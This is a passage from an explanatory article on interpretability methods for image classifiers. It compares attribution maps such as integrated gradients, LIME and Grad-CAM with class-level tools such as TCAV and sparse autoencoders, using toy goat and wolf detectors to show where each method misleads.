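The method is also linear, which helps explain why the network chose one class over another. If the company makes maps for the goat and sheep scores from the same baseline, it can subtract the sheep map from the goat map to get a map of why the network chose "goat" rather than "sheep".

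The main weakness is that the shares depend on the choice of baseline. For the rock-and-fleece photograph, a baseline with no rock and no fleece gives rock a share of 6 and fleece a share of −2. A baseline with no rock but the same amount of fleece gives them 4 and 0. The output is 0 for both baselines, so both pass Sundararajan and colleagues' check that a baseline should score close to zero. The first compares the photograph with an empty picture, and the second compares it with a picture of an equally woolly animal away from the rock. The second is closer to what the farmer is asking, since the farmer already knows that the animal has a fleece.

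With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black doesn't change along the path, so its share is zero however the network uses it. In a photograph of a black goat, the coat would get almost no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise also shows no object, but they prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges have no bearing on whether the map is faithful.

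Sundararajan et al. (2017) defended integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any good method should have, because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four corrected sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients.

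Even if a proof is correct, people can still disagree about its axioms. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only that input limits the output. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output would be zero if either input were at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

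### LIME

The three methods so far need access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only its outputs. To explain one photograph, a program takes four steps:

1. It divides the photograph into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of regions in each, and records the network's probability for the class.
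3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple model that predicts the probability by adding up one number for each visible region, using only a limited number of regions.

The fit in the last step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f(z)$ is the network's output for copy $z$, $z'$ lists which regions are visible in it, $g$ is the simple model, $D$ is the distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The numbers in $g$ are the explanation.

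In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the network gave a photograph a probability of 32% for electric guitar, 24% for acoustic guitar and 21% for Labrador. LIME produced a separate map for each class. The guitar was acoustic, and the map for "electric guitar" marked the fretboard, which suggested that the fretboard had led to the mistake. The researchers also used LIME to help students notice that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them.

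For the rock-and-fleece network, there are only four possible copies of the image. The score is 4 with both parts visible, 6 with only the fleece hidden, and 0 whenever the rock is hidden. If all four copies have equal weight and the simple model may include a constant, the best fit gives rock 5 and fleece −1. If the weights fall very steeply with distance from the original, the fit approaches rock 4 and fleece −2, because hiding only the rock lowers the score by 4 and hiding only the fleece raises it by 2.

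| Method | Rock | Fleece | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradients | 4 | 1 | Sensitivity to small changes |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | Shares of the score |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha = 1$ | 4 | 0 | Shares among the supporting evidence only |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha = 2$ | 8 | −4 | Shares with both sides enlarged |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 6 | −2 | Difference from an empty picture |
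| Integrated gradients, fleece in baseline | 4 | 0 | Difference from the same animal without rock |
| LIME, equal weights | 5 | −1 | Average effect of hiding each part |
| LIME, very steep weights | 4 | −2 | Effect of hiding each part alone |

These calculations are all correct. The company has to decide which comparison the farmer needs before it chooses a method, and then state that comparison along with the map.

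LIME's simple model can also fit badly. With equal weights, it is off by 0.5 on all four copies, because hiding the fleece matters only when the rock is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the model fits, which would at least warn the farmer. They also acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no region is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. The same would be true of a JPEG compression setting, so LIME can miss an important property of the whole image even when it handles the parts well.

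An explanation also depends on whether the method analyzes a class's score or its probability. LIME normally explains the probability, which depends on the other classes' scores as well. A LIME map for "sheep" could mark a goat's horns as evidence against "sheep" even if the sheep score doesn't depend on them.

The most serious difficulty is that the network may react to the grey patches themselves, as in deletion tests, so Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the image as natural as possible. But natural fillings can also mislead. Suppose someone hides the rock beneath a goat and asks an image generator to fill the gap realistically. If nearly all the goats in the generator's training pictures stand on rock, it will probably paint the rock back in. The goat score will then hardly change, so the rock will seem not to matter even if the network relies on it.

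### Recent recommendations

All four methods are still in use, and recent work is mostly about how to choose and apply them. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many attempts to improve LIME. A frequent complaint is that LIME is unstable. Its copies are random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations. Using more copies makes the explanations more stable but takes longer. Knab, Marton and colleagues recommend choosing a version based on the type of data and the problem that matters most, since the fixes can work against each other.

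*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One measure was how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel would do so about 61% of the time, because the objects are large and central.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Average time |
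|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | 82% | 65% | 66% | 0.03 s |
| Integrated gradients | 92% | 64% | 90% | 0.48 s |
| LIME | 94% | 87% | 90% | 1.49 s |
| AttnLRP | (not applicable) | 83% | (no rules available) | 0.06 s |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% | 0.03 s |

ResNet-50 is convolutional, ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, and EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which requires less computation than standard attention. The ranking of methods on one network correlated only weakly with their ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A company that picked its method from tests on ResNet-50 could therefore end up with a poor one for a transformer.

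Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a default that takes little compute, except for networks with linear attention. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in a late layer, weights each grid by its average gradient, and adds them up. The resulting map is coarse. On several of the networks, it is a 7 by 7 grid enlarged to cover the photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of each map's total brightness fell within the exact outline of the object. No method they scored this way exceeded 60% on any network, and much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared.

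The recommendation is based on how well the maps locate the object, which is a poor substitute for faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can mark where an object is but not which evidence a model used, so a faithful map gets a bad score if the model relies on the surroundings. For the network that learned grass and rock, a perfect map of a goat photograph would highlight the rock and score badly. Nishankar and colleagues also ignored the sign of the numbers before evaluating the maps, so an area that counted heavily *against* the class could be scored as a success. Their faithfulness test could not distinguish between the methods. Grad-CAM is therefore a sensible first choice for a quick look at where the evidence may lie, but its results here don't show that it describes the network correctly.

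*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its test results over three replacement images (black, the average colour, and a blurred copy). This makes a ranking less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but an average can hide the fact that a method works with only one of them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results also vary with the size of the hidden patches and with whether researchers track the predicted class or the correct one. These classes differ for the farmer's sheep, so the company would have to track the predicted class, "goat", to explain the mistake.

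In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) turn a heat map into a more definite claim that certain regions are enough to keep the network's answer. For each photograph in a calibration set, they find the fewest top-ranked features they can keep without changing the answer. They use these results to set a cut-off that would preserve the answer for, say, 95% of similar photographs, and apply it to new ones. With a poor heat map, they have to keep more of the picture to meet the same guarantee, so the size of the kept area measures the heat map's quality. In tests on six image datasets, whole regions gave smaller and more reliable explanations than single pixels.

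A claim with a stated error rate is more useful to a farmer than a heatmap. But the 95% is an average over photographs like those in the calibration set, and pictures from a rocky hill farm may be very different. The method also fills the discarded area with a fixed value, so it shows only that the remaining regions are enough to produce the prediction in an artificial picture. A region can also be enough without being necessary. For example, if the rock alone and the horns alone could each produce "goat", neither would be necessary.

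A perfect explanation of the prediction for the farmer's photograph would give the exact contribution of the rock, the fleece and everything else in the image to the goat score. It would not show whether the network relies on rock to identify goats in general, or which other features it would use in photographs without rock.

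## Explaining which features a class relies on

Put exactly, the buyer's question is which learned features raise or lower the goat score across images of goats, and by how much.

This is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of activations:

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j + b_c$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{cj}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Unit $j$ therefore contributes $w_{cj}a_j$ to the score of one image. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, average this contribution over the images that the network assigns to a class, and call the result the unit's importance for that class. For a network with one clear feature per unit, the calculation might look like this:

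| Learned feature | Average activation in goat photographs | Weight for "goat" | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| Horns | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| Fleece | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Daylight | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If rock also added 6 to the sheep score, it would not favour "goat" over "sheep", because the equal contributions would cancel out in the softmax. A buyer who cares about that choice needs the difference between the two contributions.

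### Encoded features and used features

Daylight has the highest activation in the table but no effect on the goat score. The network *encodes* daylight, because someone could read it from the activations, but doesn't *use* it to score goats. A network uses a feature for a class only if changing the feature changes the class score.

Researchers usually show that a network encodes a property of an image by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that a successful probe doesn't show that the model depends on the property. The activations may hold information from earlier steps that no later step uses.

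*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a language model that answers "true" or "false". The features that a probe weighted most heavily overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the answer. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the answer substantially more than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. The argument does not depend on the input being text.

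To show that a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations and watch the output. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this with a scene classifier. Removing 4 of the 512 units in one layer cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (50% by guessing) from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

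Removing a feature can also mislead. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, so other directions still held the information. If a network records rock in two places and someone deletes one, an unchanged goat score doesn't show that rock is unimportant. Jiang recommends removing directions until a new probe fails, then comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In Jiang's tests, this reversed the conclusion for some representations that had looked unused.

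### Generating a picture of the class

Activation maximisation was the earliest of the methods below to be applied to ImageNet classes. Simonyan and colleagues look for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search finds a local maximum, which isn't necessarily the global maximum.

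The resulting prototype shows something that raises the score, but it can't show how the features combine. Suppose an image contains an amount $a$ of rock and an amount $b$ of horns, the penalty is $(a^2 + b^2)/4$, and the goat score follows one of three rules:

| Goat score | Best picture | What the picture leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | Rock 2, horns 2 | Either feature raises the score without the other |
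| The smaller of $a$ and $b$ | Rock 1, horns 1 | Neither feature works without the other |
| The larger of $a$ and $b$ | Rock 2 and no horns, or the reverse | The missing feature would have been enough |

The prototypes for the first two rules show rock and horns together, although the networks would treat a goat on grass quite differently. Under the third rule, a buyer would see boulders and never learn about the horns. The problem is worse for a varied class. Simonyan and colleagues note that their pictures merge different aspects of a class, and the result may not resemble any photograph. A prototype also doesn't show how much the class relies on each feature or how often the feature occurs in real goat photographs.

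### TCAV: testing a concept that someone has chosen

A person who already suspects a concept can test it directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst takes four steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
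2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along $v$.
4. Count the photographs for which it rises.

If $h_c$ computes the class score from the layer's activations $f(x)$, the slope in step 3 is

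$$s(x) = \nabla h_c(f(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class images $X_c$ with a positive slope:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_c : s(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_c|}$$

If the zebra score rises along the striped direction for 45 of 50 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Any set of images produces a direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

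On two widely used networks, they found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and, less desirably, the concept "female" for aprons. They also used the test to discard a high score for "dotted" that appeared for zebras in some layers. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for "dumbbell", which was consistent with earlier generated pictures of dumbbells with an arm attached.

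Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they roughly knew which features the networks relied on. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different rates of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied between networks, and the scores followed it closely. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether picture or caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

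This is good evidence that TCAV can reveal a strong dependence. But the score is the fraction of images with a positive slope, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which is what the buyer asked about. A slope of 0.001 on every zebra photograph gives a score of 1, while a slope of 10 on only 60% of them gives 0.6.

### Colour scores from a network that ignores colour

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained a three-layer network to classify bars as horizontal or vertical, using an existing set of noisy black images in which the bars are red or green. Colour was independent of orientation, so it didn't help with the task. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images.

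They then ran TCAV for both concepts. Orientation raised the score in all three layers, as it should. But colour also raised the score in the first two layers and lowered it in the third, and its TCAV scores were statistically significant in two of the three layers.

The network still encoded colour, so a linear classifier could find a direction for it. If moving along that direction changed the class score slightly, but with the same sign for most images, TCAV counted those changes as much as large ones. The slopes were smaller for colour than for orientation, but TCAV's score uses only their signs. Schrouff and colleagues' corrected score averages amounts instead of counting signs. A significance test doesn't help, because a tiny effect can be consistent enough to pass.

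TCAV's method of finding its direction can also cause errors. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, note that a linear classifier uses any signal that helps it separate the two sets, including signals unrelated to the concept. Haufe and colleagues found the same problem in brain recordings. If a layer has two activations, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is now the concept and $d$ is daylight, the best direction for separating images by $s$ is again $(1, -1)$.

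If a class's score is $x_2$, the concept has no effect on it, yet the slope along $(1, -1)$ is negative for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which an analyst would read as strong evidence that the concept counts against the class. Pahde and colleagues instead use the direction in which the activations change when the concept does. Here that direction is $(1, 0)$, and the slope along it is correctly zero.

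A high TCAV score is therefore a reason to test a concept further, for example by removing it from the images. It doesn't establish that the network uses the concept.

### Whether concept directions stay the same

TCAV's random images add another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the example of an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reaches opposite conclusions about the same network. They prove that the variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and confirm this on several image classifiers.

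The TCAV score often doesn't settle in the same way. In many of their experiments, its variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to class images with a slope close to zero, where a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign and move an image in or out of the count. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results to get a steady score. An engineer who wants to remove a concept from a network might need a steady direction instead, and for that they recommend one run with as many random images as possible.

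Averaging over runs makes the score repeatable, but no number of runs would remove errors such as the colour scores on the bars. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier findings that the direction for a concept can change with the layer, the concept's position in the image, and the set of example images.

One way to get more example images is to generate them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared the directions obtained from real and generated images for 41 concepts. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the image generator, where 1 means identical. That is an angle of about 55 degrees, so a buyer who tested "striped" with generated images would be testing a noticeably different concept than with real ones.

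The same team also checked whether the networks used the concepts. They used an image editor to remove each concept from photographs of a related class, such as the grass from pictures of golf balls, and measured how far the class probability fell. They compared this drop with the change in a concept score that, unlike TCAV's, accounts for the size of the effect. For concepts whose scores fell further, the class probability also tended to fall further, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This is encouraging, though some of the edits make the test too easy, because removing "sphere" from a picture of a golf ball removes the ball itself.

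### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. Automatic concept discovery instead looks for patterns that recur in the activations and leaves people to work out afterwards what they are. Two well-known methods are ACE and CRAFT. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe both, together with sparse autoencoders, as ways of solving the same problem. Each approximates the activations $a$ of an image or part of one as a mixture of directions from a dictionary:

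$$a \approx \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of concept $k$ and $z_k$ is its strength. The methods differ in what they allow the strengths to be.

| Method | Rule for the mixture | A patch showing fur in front of rock |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Exactly one concept per patch | "Fur" or "rock", but not both |
| CRAFT | Any number of concepts, with no negative values | Some fur plus some rock |
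| Sparse autoencoder | A few concepts from a very large dictionary | Perhaps "coarse brown fur" plus "grey granite" |

A dictionary shows only what the network encodes, so researchers calculate each concept's effect on a class separately. At the last layer, concept $k$ contributes $z_k\,(w_c \cdot d_k)$ to the score for class $c$, where $z_k$ is the concept's strength, $d_k$ is its direction, and $w_c$ is the list of weights for the class. If the rock direction has a dot product of 2 with the goat weights and an average strength of 3 in goat photographs, rock adds 6 to the goat score on average. In earlier layers, the effect isn't a fixed multiple of the concept's strength, so researchers subtract the concept from the activations, run the rest of the network, and record the change in the score.

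Anything in the activations that the dictionary fails to capture can still affect the class score.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by training. An encoder calculates the strength of each feature from the activations $x$, and a decoder adds the features back together:

$$z_k = \max\bigl(0,\; w_k \cdot (x - b) + \beta_k\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

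Here $w_k$ sets what feature $k$ responds to, and $b$ and $\beta_k$ are constants. Training uses no labels. It reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising their sum or by allowing only a fixed number above zero. Fel and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of large vision networks more accurately than older ways of building a dictionary, for the same number of active concepts.

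Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained one on CLIP. They gave it each image patch separately instead of a summary of the whole image, so that a heat map can show where a feature is active. They also arranged the features in nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group therefore learns general concepts, and the larger ones add detail. The program links a specific feature to a more general one, such as "sailboat" to "ship", if the specific feature is almost never active in a patch without the general one.

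The program names a feature with the word closest to its direction in CLIP's shared space. In a study of about 1,000 features, people generally found the images for a feature consistent. However, a name that fits the images doesn't show how the feature affects a class score.

### Training the autoencoder again

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, produces different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues measured this by matching the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. For one common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in the other, so a buyer who received reports from both runs might think they described different classifiers.

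Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders, which build each direction as a mixture of real activations, and reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the improvement came from starting every run with the same dictionary, which makes agreement between the runs weak evidence of stability. When they gave the runs different starting points on a small language model, the archetypal dictionaries ended up further apart (an average distance of about 0.35) than ordinary ones (about 0.17). Stability also depends on how many features are allowed to be active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs with a limit of 64 active features, 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with 256.

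Features with similar directions may still have different effects, since they can respond to different parts of an image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore removed a feature from a vision network, separately removed its closest match from another run, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

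| Network and layer | Features in dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

When Li shuffled the matches at random, no pair passed, so the agreement isn't due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose features closely matched in direction still failed.

Some of the disagreement between runs may arise because different dictionaries can describe the same network equally well, but this doesn't explain most of it. For example, one run may have a single feature for "rock" where the other has three. Li tested this explanation by replacing a feature with a combination of several features from the other run. This produced a good match for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any setting, out of hundreds or thousands.

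Li measured the output of the whole vision network rather than a class score, so these percentages don't show how often a buyer's report would change. They are still a reason to train several autoencoders as a precaution and report only the features whose removal has the same effect on the class score in each.

### Spurious features across ImageNet

Singla and Feizi used their importance measure to search for spurious features. They examined the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, chosen mainly because networks did particularly well or badly on them. For each of these 1,160 pairs of class and unit, five paid online workers looked at the images that activated the unit most and decided whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers judged 160 pairs spurious, affecting 93 classes.

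To test whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on spurious features, the researchers added slight noise to the parts of the images showing each feature. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious features cut accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any feature of the duck itself cut it by less than 5%.

Ranking units by their average contribution can miss a feature that appears in only a few images. Suppose a feeding trough adds 8 to the goat score in a tenth of goat photographs and nothing in the rest, while horns add 2 in every photograph. The trough's average contribution is 0.8, so it ranks below the horns. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for contributions that vary within a class. They listed the contributions of all the units for each training image of the class, subtracted the class average, and used principal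 component analysis to find the combinations that varied most. The trough's contribution has a variance of 5.76 and the horns' has none, so the trough stands out. However, this method would miss a spurious feature with the same strength in every image of a class, because subtracting the average removes it.

They applied this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. For each class, a researcher looked at ten components, each shown with an artificial picture that maximised it, the five training images where it was strongest, and heat maps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all three pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

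Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They labelled feeders "hummingbird" even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The feeder was fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images. Testing networks on such photographs gives much better evidence that they use a feature than a high activation does, and it needs no artificial filling or noise.

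They built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from such photographs, with 75 images for each of 100 features. A network's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability on a real image of that class than on an image with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means the network can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score on Spurious ImageNet |
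|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The larger ImageNet has classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, which probably explains part of the improvement. The scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the team kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four networks. Subtracting the spurious components' positive contributions from the class scores raised the first network's result from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. For ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, a version of this correction raised the result by just 0.016, so this network may also represent the spurious features in directions that the correction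 doesn't affect.

Surveys like these depend on people seeing the feature in a picture. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals that have no specific location in an image.

*From What to How* (2025) later applied the same question to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. It looked for internal components that contributed far more to a class than expected, and found over 220 failures. Some involved spurious visual features, but others came from the class names. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and for compound names such as "Egyptian cat" a component may respond to only part of the name. Writing inside an image also caused errors. On test images that included 50 of the spurious features Neuhaus and colleagues had found, CLIP was less affected by spurious features than linear classifiers were. It did much worse with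 ambiguous names and writing, which researchers surveying ordinary ImageNet classifiers would have had little reason to look for.

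## Why one kind of explanation cannot replace the other

A report for the buyer and an explanation for the farmer describe the same network, but a company would have trouble deriving either one from the other. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) are more hopeful in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. They write that people can approach an understanding of a whole model by collecting explanations of single predictions. They add that "the converse is straightforward", since anyone who can interpret the whole model can explain one prediction. A detector with only two features is enough to show the problem with both ideas.

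### A wolf detector with two features

Suppose a detector measures how much snow a photograph contains and how clearly it shows a wolf's muzzle, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is the larger of the two numbers:

$$f = \max(\text{snow},\ \text{muzzle})$$

The classifier labels the photograph "wolf" if the score is 0.5 or more. A wildlife park tests it on 100 photographs of wolves, and it gets all of them right.

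| Photographs | Snow | Muzzle | Score | Score without the snow | Score without the muzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Removing the snow changes the detector's answer for 90 of the 100 photographs, and removing the muzzle changes it for 10. So "the detector relies mainly on snow" is a true class-level explanation, which describes the features behind a class across many images. It is also useful, because the park can learn from it that the detector will label a husky in the snow "wolf". But it gives the wrong reason for the 10 photographs where the answer depends on the muzzle.

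A correct heat map of one of those 10 marks only the muzzle. It is a good prediction-level explanation, meaning an account of one output. But anyone who saw only this map would conclude that the detector had learned what wolves look like, because a detector that used muzzles alone would produce the same map.

People can see that these 10 photographs contain no snow, so they won't believe that snow was the reason. The mistake is harder to spot when a photograph does contain snow. If it has 0.4 for snow and 0.8 for the muzzle, removing the snow changes nothing, while removing the muzzle lowers the score to 0.4 and changes the answer. A person who had read the class-level explanation would see the snow and wrongly accept it as the reason.

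Adding detail to the summary doesn't solve this. The park could report that removing the snow lowers the score by 0.54 on average and removing the muzzle lowers it by 0.08. These averages are correct, but neither matches any single photograph. The drops for snow and muzzle are 0.6 and 0 in some photographs, and 0 and 0.8 in the rest. The park could also report that snow decides 90% of cases and the muzzle 10%, but someone would still have to find out which group a given photograph belongs to.

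### From the whole model to one prediction

Carrillo and colleagues are right that a complete account of a model also explains its individual answers. Anyone who knows the formula for the wolf detector can put in 0.4 and 0.8 and see that the muzzle determined the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise say in their LIME paper that an account faithful everywhere would also be faithful near each image, but they add that finding one people can understand remains a challenge for complex models.

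The available class-level explanations of a deep network are summaries. An average contribution combines photographs in which a feature decided the answer with others in which it had no effect. A TCAV score shows how many photographs have a positive slope for a concept, but not which ones. A prototype leaves out the photographs. Omitting detail makes these summaries useful, but the farmer needs some of that detail.

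For a classifier whose features are all yes-or-no, an exact account exists in principle. Someone can write down every combination of features that leads to a class and join them with "or". The result is never wrong, but with only 20 features there are 1,048,576 combinations to check, and the list may include most of them. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) consider such classifiers in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* and reject this kind of account because it can be exponentially long and hard for a user to understand.

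They look instead for conditions that every member of a class must meet, which therefore apply to each individual prediction too. If a bank's model approves loans only for men, the condition "male" reveals the bias and also explains why each woman was rejected. This is the most promising way to make a class-level account explain both the model's general behavior and its individual predictions.

This kind of explanation works less well when a class has alternative features. Calautti and colleagues keep their conditions readable by allowing statements joined by "and", including statements that two features are equal or different, but not "or" in general. If snow and muzzle are each treated as present or absent, the wolf detector outputs "wolf" for snow alone, a muzzle alone, or both. No informative condition in their language holds in all three cases, so the only account without exceptions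 is an empty one that every photograph satisfies. If the detector also required four visible legs, "four legs" would be an informative condition and would explain why the detector rejected a picture of an empty field. But it wouldn't show whether snow or a muzzle had led to a particular "wolf" output.

A detailed account of a deep network would also be very long. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) estimates that a highly faithful account of a network trained on a complex visual task might contain thousands of rules or prototypes, and calls giving a user all of them an "explanation dump". Even if a company had such a list and every rule were correct, someone would have to find the rule that applied to the farmer's photograph. The result would be a prediction-level explanation, and the farmer would read that instead of the list.

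### From many predictions to a class

The opposite idea is to explain the whole classifier by combining explanations of enough single predictions. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give the best formal support for this, again for yes-or-no features. For one input, a set of features is a contrastive reason if changing those features can change the answer. For the whole classifier, a set of features is a global sufficient reason if knowing their values settles the answer, whatever the values of the other features. They prove that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every input.

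The wolf detector shows how this works. Add a third feature, trees, which the detector ignores.

| Input | Smallest changes that alter the answer |
|---|---|
| Snow only | Snow |
| Muzzle only | Muzzle |
| Snow and muzzle | Snow and muzzle together |
| Neither | Snow, or muzzle |

The smallest set that overlaps with each of these is snow and muzzle. This set leaves out trees, so explanations of single inputs have correctly identified the features that the whole detector uses.

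But the theorem requires *every possible* input, not just every photograph in a collection, so it is as impractical for real images as inference equivariance. Someone who examined only the 90 snowy photographs would find one contrastive reason, snow, and conclude that only snow matters. The resulting list of features also doesn't show how they combine. A detector that needed both snow and a muzzle would have the same global sufficient reason as one for which either was enough.

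Bassan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is harder for one input than for the whole model if the model is a neural network or a decision tree. The reverse is true for linear models. A company that planned to build its class-level account from the smallest sufficient sets for single photographs would therefore start with the harder task.

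A finite collection of explanations can also leave open how a detector will classify new photographs. Suppose a second wolf detector adds the scores for snow and muzzle instead of taking the larger. On the 100 test photographs, removing the snow or the muzzle changes the same answers for both detectors, so explanations that report only which removals change the answer are identical. But if a new photograph of a husky has 0.3 for snow and 0.3 for a wolf-like muzzle, the first detector scores it 0.3 and rejects it, while the second scores it 0.6 and labels it "wolf". Reporting the scores as well would reveal that the detectors differ, but the park would still need to work out the rule and test it on other combinations.

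### Adding up heat maps

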